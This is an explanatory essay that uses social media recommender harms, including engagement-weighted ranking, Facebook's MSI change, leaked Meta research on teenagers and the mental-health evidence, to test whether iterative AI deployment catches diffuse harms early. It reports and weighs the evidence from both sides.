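# Social media recommender harms as a precedent for slow, contested correction

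## What is engagement-based ranking, and what claim about AI does it test?

A recommender is software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order. Social media companies use recommenders to build the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Most of these feeds use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the clicks, likes, comments, shares or watch time the software predicts they will get. The older alternative, the chronological feed, lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

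Since the mid-2010s, researchers, companies, courts and governments have argued over whether engagement-based ranking harms users and society. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes critics' concern that the method selects for identity-confirming, sensational and polarizing content. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) mentions concerns about both misinformation and polarization. Parents and school districts blame feeds for depression and compulsive use among teenagers. Other critics say that recommenders lead some viewers towards extremism, or that Facebook helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The companies and some researchers dispute much of this.

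The argument also matters to people who study AI safety, because many AI developers expect to find and fix failures by releasing their systems gradually and watching what happens. Recommenders are AI systems that companies have run on billions of people, and continually adjusted, for well over a decade.

### How a feed gets its order

When a user opens or refreshes the feed, the software retrieves candidate posts, typically from both accounts the user follows and accounts the user has never heard of. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour then estimates the probability of each action the user might take, such as liking, replying, sharing or lingering. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

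LinkedIn's engineers describe this sequence in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). The actions their system predicts include a "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time, and a "contribution", which means a like, comment or share. At Instagram, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, call the same sum a "value model" and report that the late stage of ranking applies it to a few hundred candidates per request. In symbols:

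score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is its weight, and so on through all n actions. Weights can be negative. The code that X released in January 2026 predicts fifteen actions, according to PPC Land, and the negative ones, such as blocking, muting or reporting an author, lower a post's score.

X has also published the sizes of its weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the source code, in which a post earns about 20 points when a user copies its link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The table uses an invented example with three of these actions to show how such weights affect scores. It lists three posts, the probabilities that a model might predict for one user, and two scores, one that gives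 every action a weight of 1 and one that uses X's weights.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Score, equal weights | Score, X's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.27 |
| A guide to fixing a bicycle | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.165 | 0.42 |
| A political provocation | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.51 |

With equal weights, the photo comes first and the provocation last. X's weights reverse the order, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. The provocation gets 0.40 of its 0.51 points from replies, and a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. Halving the weight on replies to 2.5 would by itself put the bicycle guide first, with 0.395 points against the provocation's 0.31. A penalty can also move the provocation below the guide. If the model predicts a 1% chance that the user will block the provocateur,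 and blocking has a weight of −20, the provocation loses 0.20 points. Facebook made this general kind of change in 2018, when it gave comments and reshares more weight.

The weighted sum is the core of real ranking systems, but they are more complicated. Instagram's live formula multiplies some groups of terms, and X also considers how recent a post is and whom the user follows. Engineers can change the sum quickly. Chen and colleagues write that adding a term on Instagram is a configuration change, which engineers can ship in hours and withdraw just as fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in an analysis of code that Twitter released, notes that platforms change their weights often.

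Instagram relies heavily on an automated search to set its ranking weights. The search tries out different weights on live users and keeps those that do best on a few headline metrics. The weights are therefore a means to a goal the company has chosen. If a reformer gets one weight changed but the company keeps the same headline metrics, the next round of tuning may well undo the change.

Ranking would matter little if people read everything on offer and picked what they liked. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a post's position alone affects what people choose to read. The researchers made screenshots from r/popular, a feed of trending posts on the discussion site Reddit. The screenshots showed the same ten posts in rotated order, so that a post appeared at the top for some participants and lower down for others. Each of 585 American adults saw three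 sets of posts and had two minutes per set to choose one to three they would like to read.

Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 cut its odds of selection by about 40%, with estimates for the individual ranks running from 35% to 53%. The drop was a little smaller in raw counts, where the top place drew 13% of all selections and the tenth place 9%. A participant's declared interest in a topic raised the odds by about 40%, which does not quite make up for the lower place. Only 27 participants, or 4.6%, named position as a reason for their choices, so hardly any noticed its effect. Position changed what people paid attention to, but it had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged a post to be.

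These were static screenshots of ten posts, and the participants had instructions to choose. On a live feed, users scroll until they stop and never see most of what is ranked below that point, so the effect there could easily be larger. Position also biases the data, because a model that learns from past clicks learns partly from where earlier rankings placed items. Some companies, including YouTube, design their models to remove this bias.

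### Why companies rank by engagement

Platforms rank by engagement partly because they sell advertising, and people see more advertisements the more time they spend on a feed. The researcher Ziv Epstein gives another reason in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026): "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it as the primary metric." A like arrives within seconds, costs nothing to collect and comes from nearly every user, which no survey can match.

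Engagement-based ranking also has a respectable theory behind it, which economists call revealed preference: people's choices are better evidence of what they want than what they say they want. On this view, a user who spends an hour on quarrels wants quarrels, and a company that withheld them would be putting its own taste in place of the user's. The argument is a serious one, because most of us claim to want more things that are good for us than we choose.

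The weakness of engagement-based ranking is that people click for reasons they would not endorse on reflection, such as provocation or habit. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so the prediction depends a good deal on how often that person likes posts in general and correspondingly less on the post itself. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that engagement-based ranking on Twitter amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

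Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap in terms of people's values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 X users on a standard psychological scale of 19 values, then compared the posts in each person's "Following" and algorithmic "For You" feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to gain a place in "For You" than posts that agreed with them. Replies seem to be part of the reason. 404 Media quotes the study's finding that Democratic users in particular reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking then treats those replies as a signal to show them more such posts.

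*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when researchers let people rank their own feeds by the values they hold, the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement order.

These studies establish that engagement and stated value differ, so a company that optimises one cannot assume it is serving the other. They do not prove that the stated value is the true one. People flatter themselves in surveys, and Epstein concedes that a feed built on self-declared values could do little more than echo personal tastes. Replacing engagement is also hard. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a trial on millions of Twitter users that treated a click on "See less often" as a sure sign that a user did not value a post, and inferred from those clicks how much evidence of value each other action carried. The researchers had no easy way to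 evaluate the result, because engagement figures could not show whether they had measured something better than engagement.

### The early-correction claim

*How we think about safety and alignment*, by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes a principle called iterative deployment. The company releases steadily more capable models, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next model. OpenAI believes "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it gives society time to adapt and the developer feedback. The company also aims to begin countermeasures as bad effects start to appear, so that it can "address issues before they escalate".

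Experience supports this to some extent. In an earlier post on the misuse of its language models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it would have learned far less from research alone.

The early-correction claim is that releasing AI systems step by step reveals their failures early, while the failures are small, and that developers then fix them. But OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones, and it allows that some future risks may be unacceptable whatever the benefits.

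Four things have to happen for the claim to hold in a given case. Somebody has to notice the failure, and they have to do so early, before the product is so widespread or profitable that changing it is painful. They have to attribute the failure to the product, even though the people affected are living through many other changes. And somebody with power over the product has to fix it. When a customer uses a language model to write fraudulent emails, most of these steps are easy, since the developer may have a log of the request, a date and the offending text.

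Diffuse harm, by contrast, is spread thinly over many people and occurs alongside other causes, so no single case proves it. Suppose, for illustration, that a feed raises the yearly rate of depression among its teenage users from 10 in 100 to 11 in 100. With ten million such users, that makes 100,000 extra cases a year. Ten of every eleven depressed teenagers would have become depressed anyway, and no doctor could tell which one became depressed because of the feed. Only a comparison of large groups that were otherwise alike could reveal the effect. Such a harm is likely to have a long detection lag, which is the time between the start of a harm and public evidence good enough to act on. The definition specifies public evidence because a company may know a good deal before anyone else does.

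AI developers are aware of harms like this. At a Dubai summit in February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "very subtle societal misalignments" through which things go badly wrong without any ill intention (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's list of possible failures includes rising social tension and shifts in a society's dominant values. But the safeguards it describes, such as capability tests, outside attempts to break the model and monitoring after release, are suited to failures that show up in a model's behavior on a particular occasion. They would probably all miss a slow change in how people treat one another.

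Altman has also made the best-known remark linking this worry to social media, calling algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", meaning systems that pursue something other than what people want from them. An essay in the newsletter jasmi.news, about AI assistants that flatter their users, quotes the remark and adds that our failure to design feeds we are happy with is a reason for more pessimism about AI alignment. Both remarks are brief, and neither examines the early-correction claim in detail. A fuller case against the claim would start from the platforms' excellent tools for measurement. Every new term in Instagram's formula is tested in a randomised experiment on live users, a standard of evidence that most industries never reach. If the alleged harms still went unseen for years, plentiful feedback cannot be enough, because an experiment detects only the outcomes that someone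 decided to record.

The precedent is much weaker if the harms turn out to be small, or to come mostly from elsewhere, because the companies then had little to correct. It would still matter, since a dispute that runs for a decade without settling whether a product does serious damage is a problem for a safety strategy that depends on noticing harm. But correcting a real harm slowly is a different failure from taking a long time to resolve a false alarm, and anyone who cites social media against the early-correction claim needs to say which one they mean.

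A fix, or correction, is a change meant to reduce a harm, and it can act at three levels. It can change access, meaning who may use the product and for how long, as a minimum age or a night-time cut-off does. It can change a feature, such as autoplay or the public count of likes. Or it can change the ranking objective, the quantity engineers build the recommender to maximise.

In the invented feed above, banning users under sixteen would leave the political provocation at the top for everybody else. Hiding the like counts would probably leave it there too. Lowering the weight on replies would move it down. These kinds of correction sometimes overlap. Removing the reply button changes a feature, but it also removes replies from the ranking score. A chronological feed is a new feature if users can switch it on, but it replaces the objective if everyone must use it. Changing the weights is about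 the easiest correction to engineer, taking a few hours, but it also affects the company's earnings most directly.

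## When did the companies learn of harms, and when did the public?

To test the early-correction claim on social media, we need to know when the company first had reason to suspect each alleged harm and when outsiders found out. For most companies, nobody outside knows the first date. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and also owns Instagram, is the exception because its internal documents have come out twice. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave copies to Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which used them for a series called the Facebook Files. Later, school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube obtained more through the courts. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes these at length.

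### The 2018 change to the News Feed

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. According to Rachel Metz of CNN Business, the company drew up a remedy that December and launched it early in 2018. It would rank the News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, so Facebook would favour those interactions, even if people spent less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in training videos and memos that the company was also motivated by fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

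Facebook gave each interaction a number of points. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 15 to 30 points for comments in January 2018, depending on length. The 5-point weight for emoji reactions was older than the other weights, and *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces it to 2017.

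As with X's weights, a hostile comment counted as much as a friendly one. A popular list of things white people say, published by the online publisher BuzzFeed, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Even at 15 points each, and before any multiplier, those comments counted the same as 240,000 likes.

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

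Some employees already had doubts. One asked, "Is Ranking Good?" in a presentation that Gizmodo, which published some of the leaked ranking documents, dates to 6 May 2018. That summer data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, junk science and gross images, and that his staff felt pressure to make them. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative and blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

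Most of these witnesses had a reason to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties could use the algorithm to excuse their own nasty campaigns. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, also pointed out that some partisan divisions were growing long before Facebook existed.

Better evidence came from the company's product tests. Its data scientists had identified a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score for the comments and reshares it was likely to get further along a chain of resharing. A post could therefore rise in your feed because people several steps away were likely to argue about it. When the team weakened this term for posts about civic life and health, less false content spread. The tests are good evidence that the ranking helped spread falsehoods, but not of how those falsehoods affected readers.

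Acting on the findings took much longer. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting how far posts spread beyond the original author's friends and followers. The same year staff proposed lowering the weight of emoji reactions, but the proposal failed at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. An internal study that November found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on low-quality news and health misinformation than on other civic and health posts, according to the Washington Post text that Canal Meio reproduces.

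Facebook weakened downstream MSI for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to weaken it for other kinds of post too. By her account he was open to testing this, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Facebook did reduce the weight of emoji reactions that year. The Hill reports a cut to one and a half times the weight of a like, while *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists reactions at 0 to 2 points by September. The angry face ended up at zero, which had no effect on Facebook's engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the Post's reporting. If so, the company gave up nothing it cared about in making this correction.

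The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the angry face had received too much attention. Every reaction except the like counted five times as much as a like, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" promoted far more posts than "angry" did. This is a fair correction to the headlines, but it does not refute the November 2019 finding, because a reaction can be rare overall and still be concentrated on the worst posts.

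Outsiders could see some of the effect by 2019. A report that year, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. But the surveys, memos and refused proposals stayed inside the company until September 2021, three years and eight months after the launch. In August 2021 Facebook had announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts. User surveys prompted that move, which followed criticism of how the platform was used before the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

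All these corrections changed the ranking objective, though only for some topics or signals, and Facebook made them without a court order. The documented pressure for the 2020 changes came from the company's own staff.

### What Instagram's researchers found about teenagers

The starting date is harder to establish for teenagers, because people disagree about when the harm began and whether there was any. In the summer of 2017 a Facebook intern surveyed 1,300 users for a note on whether the company had made people addicted, but the survey concerned Facebook's users in general. The earliest dated study of Instagram and self-image in the school districts' brief is from 2018. It covered 5,793 randomly selected people and found that age and gender were the strongest predictors of negative social comparison, which means feeling worse after measuring yourself against others. The lawyers also cite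 a list of "known negative effects" on teenagers, including increased anxiety. They date it to 2017 in one place and to around the end of 2019 in another, so its date is unreliable.

In the autumn of 2019 Instagram's researchers circulated two slide decks on the subject. For one, they had asked people which of a list of hard experiences they had recently been through, and whether Instagram had made each one better or worse. The answers led to the most quoted line of the Facebook Files, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) published the line on 14 September 2021 and reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it.

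In public, the company had been more positive. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health, and in May Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described the effect on teenagers' well-being as probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal research that August, Facebook sent six pages that did not include it. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and prominent critic, had visited headquarters in January 2020 for a briefing on Instagram's efforts to reduce social pressure. He says nobody there suggested that the company had research showing a problem.

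Facebook's head of research replied within two weeks in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), which explained that the "one in three" was a share of girls who had already reported body image issues. Among those girls, 22% said Instagram made matters better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other eleven issues in the slide, including anxiety and loneliness, more of the affected girls said "better" than "worse". Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* adds that fewer than 150 teenage girls, in six countries, answered the body image questions. Even in a random sample of 150, a result of one in three would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random.

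These criticisms are right about the slide, but larger surveys don't have the problem of small samples. In one of more than 50,000 users, which the school districts' lawyers cite, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with that of others on Instagram. In another, of 100,000 people, about one in ten reported negative comparison often or always. But a larger sample can't fix a problem with the question. A girl who says that Instagram made her feel worse about her body is guessing how she would have felt without it, and she may be wrong in either direction. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2021), the psychologist Candice Odgers described the large peer-reviewed studies of young people and media as "mostly null".

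Instagram first responded to such findings before the leak. In November 2019, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, the company introduced Project Daisy, a trial of hiding the public count of likes, which teenagers had said made them anxious. Wells and colleagues found that staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that the trial had not changed overall measures of well-being. The company still gave all users the option to hide like counts in May 2021, after executives argued that parents and the press would approve.

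After the leak, outside pressure brought a faster result. Before the end of September, Facebook had paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13, a product that did not yet exist. It had also released the two slide decks with its own notes, as Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* (2021) reported. In November, state attorneys general opened an investigation, which Fitton (2022) gives as background to an academic assessment of the slides.

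Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, worked with a team that surveyed about 238,000 users about what had happened to them in the previous seven days. Among Instagram users under 16, The Record reports, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in that week. Self-report is much less of a weakness here, since a child who gets such a message knows it happened and on which app. But the figure does not show that ranking was responsible, and changing how the feed is ordered might do little for a child whom strangers can message. *Hawley Questions Facebook Whistleblower on Big Tech’s Rampant Child Exploitation Problems*, from Senator Hawley's office, records that Béjar put the number in a 2021 memo to executives. The public first heard of it in November 2023, when the Wall Street Journal ran the story just before Béjar testified to the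 Senate (Common Sense Media, *Common Sense Calls Whistleblower Evidence Against Meta a “Smoking Gun”*, 2023).

### Project Mercury

The court filings unsealed in November 2025 also revealed an experiment. In late 2019 Meta's researchers, who thought little of the outside literature on Facebook and well-being, designed their own study with the survey firm Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as normal. They would then use surveys, the apps' own logs and data from people's phones to measure changes in participants' well-being, polarization, news consumption and social lives. Random assignment would have let them compare otherwise similar groups, a comparison missing from the slides.

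The project never got past pilot tests. People who had stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to September 2020 slides quoted in the brief. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta then shut the research down, saying that media coverage had influenced the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked internally whether that could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that keeping a bad result quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies.

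Meta says publicly that the method failed. Legal Reader quotes Stone as explaining that the researchers ran a pilot to see whether they could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel what they expect to feel, and stopped when they could not. By Meta's account, the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

The objection has some force. People know when they have given up Facebook, so a deactivation study cannot have a placebo group. But the deactivation studies that academics have run and published have the same limitation, and it is more a reason to refine the design than to abandon the question. Researchers could, for instance, have asked participants beforehand what they thought of Facebook. If expectation explained everything, those who started with a good opinion should have gained little or nothing. The plaintiffs' case is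 also incomplete, because their lawyers' description of the pilot gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement was large or trivial. A week without Facebook is also weak evidence about how Instagram affects teenagers.

In December 2020 Facebook answered "No" to two written questions from the Senate, which asked whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or with signs of anxiety. The school districts' lawyers call this a lie. The Mercury pilot does not prove that, because it was not a study of teenage girls. But in 2018 the company had matched the survey answers of 20,000 users with a month of data on their behaviour, so it had the means to look for a correlation.

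### How long each lag was

The table lists the dates. Its last two columns measure time from the first internal signal, because the start of the harm is known only for the ranking change, which launched in January 2018.

| Alleged harm | First internal signal | First response | First public evidence | Signal to response | Signal to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rewards outrage | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020 | 2019 (outside report); September 2021 (internal documents) | Nearly 2 years | About 1 year; about 3 years |
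| Instagram worsens body image | 2018 | November 2019 | September 2021 (internal documents) | 1 to 2 years | About 3 years |
| Unwanted sexual advances on Instagram | 2021 | None, in Béjar's account | November 2023 | – | About 2 years |
| Facebook lowers mood (Mercury pilot) | September 2020 | None; Meta ended the study | November 2025 | – | 5 years 2 months |

The public dates for body image and mood are when the company's own evidence became public. By 2021, outside researchers had been warning about teenagers and social media for years, but with much poorer data.

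Facebook noticed the trouble with its new ranking within months, roughly as the early-correction claim predicts. The delay came afterwards, when people with evidence of a problem needed approval from people who were watching engagement. One former Instagram researcher told Wells and colleagues that the team stood "directly between people and their bonuses". Public knowledge might have shortened the delay, but the only available comparison is crude. Facebook paused work on Instagram for children within two weeks of the leak, but took until 2020 to cut the weight on emoji reactions.

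A defender of the company can reasonably reply that these signals were weak, and that no firm rebuilds its main product because of a focus group. Raychoudhury points out that the finding that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression came from 40 teenagers, chosen because they were already struggling. But weak signals are a reason to do stronger research, which the company attempted with Mercury.

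### What the documents can prove

The documents are strong evidence of what the company knew and when, because they are dated and several record what executives received. Zuckerberg, for example, was sent the 2018 survey, which put severe "problematic use" at 3.1% of American users and mild problematic use at 55%. The company used the term for use that people struggle to control and that damages their sleep, work or relationships. It published the 3.1% as an upper bound. In 2019, its researchers surveyed 42,000 people in several countries with revised questions and arrived at 12.5%. According to the school districts' lawyers, the company has never published that figure.

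The same numbers are weak evidence of harm. The estimate quadrupled when researchers changed the questions and the countries, so it depends heavily on how they measure, and neither survey can show whether Facebook caused the problems or attracted people who already had them.

The documents were also selected, first by a whistleblower, then by reporters, and then by lawyers trying to win a case. Facebook says its slides deliberately highlighted the worst results because the research was meant to find things to improve. Both the selection and the emphasis would make the record look worse than the truth.

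Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told senators in written answers that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, such as harm to children, at every stage. He said they ruled out entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data (Sattizahn, 2025). Staff who remembered the 2021 leaks also grew careful. One person working on a 2023 study of 4,000 American teenagers did not want it to have a catchy acronym, because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. So a lack of alarming slides from recent years would be poor evidence that Instagram had become safer.

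## Does social media harm adolescents' mental health?

Meta's leaked research could not show whether Instagram made teenagers unhappy or attracted teenagers who were already unhappy. Academic researchers have argued over the same question for most of a decade. Haidt, in *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic*, counts himself and the psychologist Jean Twenge among the "alarm ringers". His list of sceptics includes Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski, Christopher Ferguson and Jeff Hancock.

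Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the fullest case for harm in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026). They are confident that ordinary use is not safe for teenagers today. They also consider it highly plausible that the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries.

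Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that bullies, extortionists and sexual predators reach millions of teenagers through these apps. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary use gradually causes depression and anxiety.

The dispute is also about how much proof to demand. Haidt and Rausch want readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, where the side with the more likely story wins, because they think making teenagers wait until 16 for an account would do little harm, while wrongly calling the apps safe could do a great deal. A sceptic can question whether the wait would do so little harm, since 74% of American teenagers in a Pew Research Center survey said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported. In the same body of surveys, 25% of girls and 14% of boys said it harmed their mental health.

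### Timing and the cross-country trends

Haidt writes in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* that an "epidemic of mental illness" began at the same time, around 2012, in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That is roughly when teenagers there began to carry social media on smartphones. In the United States, the number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to survey data cited in *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022).

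Haidt and Rausch add evidence from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-old students. Life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 between 2012 and 2018. One country's economy or exam system could not explain a decline that broad.

But comparisons between countries give little support to the theory that social media caused the decline in young people's happiness. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Executive summary* that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is equally common there. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), which reviewed the Gallup polling in the same volume, notes that heavier American use seems to explain only a small difference between the United States and Britain.

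Other things also matter more than social media to how teenagers feel. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a high and a low sense of belonging at school is four times the gap between those with low and high social media use, according to a digest of the World Happiness Report. Haidt and Rausch could answer that social media may have weakened belonging, since American teenagers were spending much less time with friends well before the pandemic. That is possible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because any rival cause can then be treated as one of the ways social media does harm.

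### Correlations, and the choices behind them

Heavy users report worse mental health, and few people on either side deny it. The two sides disagree about the size of the difference. Haidt and Rausch rely on a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys were in the heavy group.

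Hancock's 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Mark Zuckerberg defended his company to the Senate, he cited a National Academies report that drew on this meta-analysis. But Hancock's measure of wellbeing combined depression and anxiety with happiness, a sense of purpose and social life. The correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety alone.

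The result went from nothing to something modest because the analysts chose a different outcome, not because anyone had miscalculated. Haidt and Rausch report a similar jump in three large datasets when other researchers narrowed the question from all teenagers to girls, from all digital media to social media, and from general wellbeing to depression and anxiety. Each step is reasonable, since the theory was mostly about depression in girls, but narrowing a question until the number grows is justified only if the researchers had their reasons before they saw the results.

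Even the larger correlations are small when judged by the share of variation they account for. That share is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the differences in anxiety between teenagers. Twenge and two colleagues argue in the World Happiness Report that this measure is misleading. The correlation between having the polio vaccine and developing paralytic polio was about 0.01, yet people without the vaccine were 3.56 times as likely to develop it. Their arithmetic is correct, and a large difference in risk can produce a tiny correlation when the outcome is rare. But polio researchers also had trials showing that the vaccine caused the difference.

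Twenge's own data, from more than 270,000 pupils in the 2022 PISA survey, do not fully support either side. Girls who browsed social networks for less than an hour a day rated their lives 6.71 out of 10 on average, while those who browsed for more than seven hours averaged 6.07. The drop was much larger in Britain and Ireland, from 6.37 to 5.22. Among boys, the difference was slight worldwide and not statistically significant in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East and North Africa. Girls who never used social networks averaged 6.40, the same as girls who used them for three or four hours. If harm depended only on hours of use, non-users should have had the highest average. They probably differ from users in other ways, perhaps through poverty, strict parents or having few friends to follow.

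Surveys that follow the same teenagers for years can at least show whether heavy social media use or poor mental health came first. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Odgers wrote that when such studies find a link, it suggests that young people who already have mental-health problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and point to an American study of 6,595 adolescents aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. They accept that some studies also find that symptoms predict later use.

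The newest large study followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. It found that compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls (Dolan 2026, *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*). It found no such cycle for anxiety, although anxiety correlated more strongly than depression with social media use in Hancock's data.

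*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) pooled long-running studies from around the world. Across 153 of them, social media use had correlations of 0.09 to 0.21 with a range of problems, including depression, self-injurious thoughts and substance use, according to HealthDay (2026). The association is real and fairly stable. But social media use coming before a problem does not prove that it caused the problem, because something else, such as trouble at home, can lead a child to use the phone more and later become depressed.

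### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early history provided something closer to an experiment. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages until September 2006, when it opened to the public. Once a college had access, most of its students joined. Braghieri and colleagues matched the opening dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a national student health survey, which colleges ran twice a year. In simplified form, they estimated:

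poor mental health = college group + survey date + β × (Facebook available) + student and college characteristics + chance

The "college group" term accounts for lasting differences between colleges, such as some being more selective. The "survey date" term accounts for whatever affected all students at once, such as a recession. β is then the extra change at colleges that had just received Facebook. As an invented example, if the index of poor mental health rose by 0.12 at those colleges and by 0.035 elsewhere over the same months, β would be 0.085.

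The real estimate was also 0.085 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Braghieri and colleagues translate this into a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect on mental health is about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. It was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits already put them at risk, who also reported more diagnoses, more therapy and more use of antidepressants. Students living off campus, poorer students and those outside fraternities and sororities suffered more, which fits the explanation that students were comparing their own social lives with everyone else's.

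The method assumes that students' mental health at the different colleges would have followed parallel paths without Facebook. There was some reason to doubt this, because the first colleges to get Facebook were more selective and their students had worse mental health to begin with. The economists checked whether the paths were diverging before Facebook arrived and re-estimated the effect with several other methods, and the result held. The survey's average response rate of 37% is a weakness, though they found no meaningful change in who answered after Facebook arrived.

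This study is probably the best causal evidence in the dispute. Under what the economists call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival accounts for a fairly modest share, about 24%, of the increase in severe depression among college students over the last two decades. The study also illustrates the detection lag, since its last survey answers date from spring 2008 and the paper appeared in 2022.

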